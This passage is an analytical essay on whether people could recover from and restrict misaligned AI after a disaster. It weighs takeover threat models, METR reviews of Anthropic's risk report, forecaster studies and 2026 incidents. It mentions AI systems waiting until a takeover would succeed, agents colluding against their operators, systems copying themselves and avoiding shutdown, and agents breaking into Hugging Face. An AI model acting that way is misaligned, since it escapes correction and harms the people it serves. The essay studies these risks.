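This partly supports Soares. Small gains in reliability can turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, much as he said about a design for nanomachines that is 90% complete. But failed attempts also help defenders, since an intruder that gets through 22 steps and fails at the next has given them 22 chances to notice it. If takeover attempts work the same way, people would see some fail before one succeeded, unless the system foresaw that it would fail and waited.

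Computer security is also only one of the abilities a system would need. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares thought his disagreement with Carlsmith might come from the difference between narrow and general abilities, and he expected the general ones to "hit the Earth like a hammer". A trend in one narrow field can't confirm or refute that. The security results lower b moderately for someone who expected slow progress, but only slightly for someone who already expected rapid progress and is unsure whether it will come in jumps.

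Soares also told Carlsmith that once people had lost control of a dangerous system, it could become more dangerous surprisingly fast because it might improve itself. METR has looked at how much AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

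Outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Faster research inside a company is also a poor guide to what an escaped system could do. Anthropic has enormous data centres and staff who want the work to succeed, while an escaped system would have to find computing power without attracting attention. Faster research could also help people if some of it goes into alignment and defence.

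### Why the present risk is low

METR's other recent review may be the most informative about b today. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but redacted nothing.

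If they are right, people could probably recover from a disaster caused by systems like these, because the systems are not capable enough to hold on to power. For a disaster in the near future, that supports a high b and an estimate closer to Aschenbrenner's than to Soares's. But this reason disappears as AI improves, and the correction premise covers disasters up to 2070. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, that would be better evidence about later systems, since developers might be able to strengthen the safeguards as AI became more capable.

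Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that people would be likely to prevent catastrophic harm from kinds of misalignment that they already know about or that appear only in certain situations. It calls prevention only "somewhat likely" in the cases that matter most for b, where the misalignment is severe, affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has not been discovered. Its listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, which is close to what Soares feared.

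None of these judgements comes from a direct measurement of b. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Estimates of how well people could recover decades from now must be even less certain. This is a reason to distrust very high or very low values of b, including the near-certainty that Thorstad's 0.5% requires.

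### Observations that would change b

A version of Zero Energy with active defenders would be much more informative than the original. The institute could give a security team AI tools as capable as the attacker's, tell the team that an intruder was present, and measure how long the team took to remove the intruder and whether the intruder got back in. b should rise if the defenders usually succeeded, and fall by more than it did after the December result if they failed even when they knew what to look for.

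Researchers could test rivalry by giving agents from different companies opposing goals and a way to report one another to humans. Aschenbrenner's case would be stronger if the agents reported one another even when they could gain more by cooperating. If agents from rival companies made deals at the expense of the people running them, that would lower b much further than the July incident, in which all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

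Soares's estimate depends most on the gap between AI that can cause serious damage and AI that people can't remove. Suppose misaligned systems cause tens of billions of dollars of damage every year for five years, and people shut down the systems responsible each time. That would be strong evidence that survivable disasters are common, especially if the systems became much more capable over those years. But if the first model capable of that much damage could also survive every attempt to remove it in a realistic test, Soares's estimate would look much more accurate.

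Faster detection would also raise b. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A developer could check whether its detection has improved by placing harmless test agents in its own network and timing how long its staff take to find them all. Governments could also test whether banks, hospitals and power stations could work for a month without AI. If they could, people could shut down systems they did not understand while they looked for the ones that caused the damage.

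## Whether governments and companies would act after a disaster

The other probability in the two-part model, r, is the chance that people permanently stop misaligned AI after a disaster, given that they still can. This would normally require three things. People would have to recognise that the AI systems' objectives had caused the harm, rather than a criminal or an ordinary software fault. Governments or companies would then have to restrict such systems. The restrictions would have to hold in every country able to build these systems until researchers knew how to align them.

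Good odds on each can still multiply to a mediocre total. If each has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then:

r = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 20% for the correction premise requires r to be at least 80%, which would take about 93% on each. That requirement is a little too strict, because people might succeed in other ways. A frightened government might ban advanced AI without understanding what went wrong, or researchers might find a cheap alignment method before weak restrictions collapsed.

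Soares and Nanda doubted that people would recognise the problem. Soares thought developers could blame a disaster on a system's stupidity, and Nanda thought the people in charge would be biased. Carlsmith was more hopeful, since harm from AI may be easier to trace than harm from greenhouse gases. He and Aschenbrenner thought a bad enough disaster would bring restrictions, while Kokotajlo expected superficial repairs. But Carlsmith was much less sure that restrictions would last, and he disagreed with Aschenbrenner more about this than about whether governments would act. Lifland's point that humanity must succeed every time is also mostly about whether restrictions would last.

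### The bets on pandemics

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares offered the clearest test of these views. He bet, without setting a deadline, that even after Covid-19 the world would neither stop gain-of-function research everywhere nor build and maintain the means to make vaccines quickly.

He has been right about gain-of-function research, although the United States did eventually restrict it. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order required a plan to control privately funded research but did not stop it,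 and it could not stop foreign laboratories with other funding.

The Trump administration believed that Covid-19 had come from a laboratory and acted on that belief, which suggests that recognizing a disaster's cause matters a great deal to whether governments act.

The United States had also paused funding earlier, in October 2014, for experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, after accidents at federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in December 2017, two years before Covid-19 appeared. The pause's short duration is a bad sign for r, since restrictions on AI might have to last for decades.

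The bet on vaccines has had a more mixed result. Several governments have built some of what Soares had in mind. Britain, Canada and Australia made long-term agreements with Moderna, which developed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines, to produce mRNA vaccines domestically, which scientists can redesign quickly for a new virus. But in August 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

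International agreement has been slow as well. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to prepare better, but it does not ban gain-of-function research or let the organisation give orders to governments. Members postponed negotiating a central part, which covers sharing samples of dangerous germs and the products made from them. The United States had already withdrawn from the negotiations and left the organisation in January 2026. An AI agreement without the United States would achieve very little, because many of the companies most able to build dangerous systems are American.

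A pandemic is only a moderately good model for an AI disaster, though. In both cases, the harm can cross borders within days and one careless country can endanger the rest. But viruses also pass naturally from animals to people, so even a complete ban on gain-of-function research would leave much of the danger in place. Restricting AI after an AI disaster would address the cause. AI developers are also easier to find, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, while many university laboratories can modify a virus.

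Restricting AI would be harder in other ways. Few voters would notice the end of gain-of-function research, but millions would lose tools they use at work if governments switched off advanced AI. An AI could also offer officials something in return for leaving it alone, which a virus can't do. The record since Covid-19 is therefore good evidence that international agreement is slow and that governments lose interest in preparing, but weaker evidence that they would fail to restrict a technology that had plainly just attacked them.

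### Smaller accidents

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith predicted that people might react very strongly to small incidents, such as accidents with self-driving cars. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. Cruise's owner, General Motors, eventually stopped funding the taxi service, while its rival Waymo kept expanding.

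Regulators acted quickly after one injury, but against only one company. They could correct a fault in a single developer's AI systems in the same way. If every developer's systems had the same fault because nobody knew how to align them, suspending one company would achieve much less.

Nuclear power, which Carlsmith also mentioned, shows that a restriction can last without spreading. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Neighboring France kept its reactors and built more. Italy could reasonably accept this, because closing a reactor mostly benefits the people who live near it. But a ban on advanced AI in one country would do little to protect that country from a misaligned system built in another.

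### What forecasters expected a warning shot to change

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, labelled "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned the reviews of Carlsmith's draft, paid for the study.

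For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and in video calls. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, as the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

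Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, lists four main sources of disagreement, including how adequately society would respond to the dangers. A sceptic with the alias Blake thought that "humans have a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group seemed to believe.

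The next table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Each of the last two columns gives the risk of catastrophe if the event happens, followed in brackets by the risk if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the figures in brackets from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk (concerned) | Risk (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
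| AI kills over 10,000 people or does over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 32% (22%) | 0.25% (0.10%) |
| Two escalating AI disasters, ten-minute answer | 9% | 0.2% | 37% (23%) | 0.32% (0.10%) |
| Two escalating AI disasters, one-hour answer | 5% | 0.25% | 17% (23%) | 1.3% (0.10%) |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% (21%) | 0.10% (0.10%) |
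| The US government adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies | 36% | 50% | 18% (28%) | 0.10% (0.14%) |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% (22%) | 0.09% (0.10%) |

A single warning shot, the event in the top row, would make both groups more worried. They may still have expected people to respond to it, because the event would also reveal that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, and most participants seem to have taken this into account. The concerned group's 32% could mean that the new evidence alone would raise their estimate to 40% and society's response would then lower it by a fifth. It could equally mean that they expected no useful response.

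In the question about escalating disasters, the first event kills at least 10,000 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, and a second event within three years is about ten times as bad. When concerned participants spent an hour on this question instead of ten minutes, their median estimate of the risk after such disasters fell from 37% to 17%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have imagined that people had learned from the first disaster, and others that they had plainly failed to. Rosenberg and colleagues take the drop in the median as a reason to doubt how robust any single forecast of this kind is.

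These answers still come closest to r. Even after two escalating disasters, the median sceptic gave humanity a 98.7% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave it 83%. These estimates look far more hopeful than those of most of Carlsmith's reviewers, but the second disaster needed to cause only $10 billion of damage, a hundredth of Carlsmith's threshold. The study also counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent AI government that left billions of people alive would not count.

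The concerned group's answers to the policy questions suggest that they expected restrictions, but not ones strong or widespread enough to make much difference. They thought the United States would probably require testing, but the median participant would not have changed their estimate of the risk if it did. They gave an enforced international pause only a 5% chance, though it would have cut their estimate to 9%.

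The sceptics gave mandatory testing only a 10% chance, so their optimism did not depend on early regulation. Many expected people to react once the danger was visible. Blake thought a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it caused enough alarm, but would have worried more if the harm had continued or escalated. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI without deploying it widely, for any reason, such as coordinated decisions or cost. The concerned group's median was 4%.

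A warning can also come from a test. The question whose answer would narrow the disagreement most, on average, was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Some concerned participants said such a finding would make them less worried, because people would have caught the danger in time and might act. Others thought it would mainly mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, averaged over both possible answers. A negative answer would narrow the gap by reassuring the concerned participant, but a positive one would widen it from about 23 percentage points to 30.

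Real political events seem to have changed participants' estimates more than their forecasts implied. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would not change their estimates much. But six lowered their risk estimates during the study, three of them because of the political response to AI that spring. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made a slowdown look more likely.

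Another participant expected the United States and the European Union to adopt regulation that would meaningfully reduce the risk. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Newer forecasts cover only parts of the question, because neither the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey nor Kokotajlo's recent estimates assume that a disaster has happened.

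### The response to AI incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test for institutions. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The company at least did not deny that something had gone wrong.

California's lawsuit is the clearest response to the attack. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months later, and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court might accept that claim without deciding whether the agents were misaligned. This matters for r because a company can improve its safeguards by isolating its tests better, without changing what its agents try to do.

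The White House accord is harder to classify. President Trump and the companies signed this set of voluntary commitments on 29 September, less than three months after the attack. The attack may have hastened the accord, but the timing doesn't prove it. The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

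The state laws were already under way when the attack happened. New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act seven months earlier, in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar California law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for reporting. Illinois's governor signed a third law in July 2026, the month of the attack, but legislators had probably passed it by then, since their session normally ends in May. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028.

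These responses were faster than the response to Covid-19. Although the attack did little lasting harm, within five months a state had sued and six companies had agreed to outside audits. The United States took five years to restrict gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions. The New York and Illinois laws apply only to large developers, which also fits Anonymous 1's point that few organisations will be able to build APS systems.

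The response was slight, however, compared with what a lasting correction would need. The accord is voluntary, and the state laws mainly require companies to publish, report and submit to checks, not to stop. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. OpenAI has since built GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test.

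This record should slightly raise the estimated chance that people would recognise an AI failure and respond in some way. It is weak evidence about whether they would impose a worldwide halt, because nobody would expect one after a break-in at a single technology company. Audits and incident reports may also help mainly by preventing trillion-dollar disasters, and the correction premise assumes that prevention has failed.

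Kokotajlo's prediction that AI risk would become a partisan issue has not clearly come true. A Republican president and Democratic governors have both supported some controls, though they disagree about who should set the rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeds and Congress does not replace those laws, some restrictions could disappear before any disaster.

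### Observations that would change r

Meeting the accord's December deadline would prove little, since hiring an auditor is easy. It would be much more informative if an auditor objected to a model that a company badly wanted to release, and the company delayed it. If companies dismissed auditors who raised objections, r should fall.

From January, New York will require incident reports, which could show how well companies recognise misalignment. It would be a better sign if a company attributed an incident to its system's objectives, with evidence that outsiders accept, than if it blamed a setup error and promised to fix it. Governments could also rehearse by giving investigators from several countries the records of a simulated AI disaster and timing how long they take to agree on its cause.

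A restriction would have to cost a leading developer a lot of money and survive a change of president to show that restrictions can last. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and Biden's order on AI both ended under the next president. If Congress required audits by law and a later administration of the other party kept the requirement, that would be better evidence than several new voluntary agreements.

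The greatest uncertainty is whether countries would act together. An agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres would raise r considerably, even if it covered only a few sites at first. A six-month pause that both governments enforced would raise it more. But if an AI disaster forced one country to stop and the other used the time to overtake it, r should fall sharply, however strict the first country's laws were.
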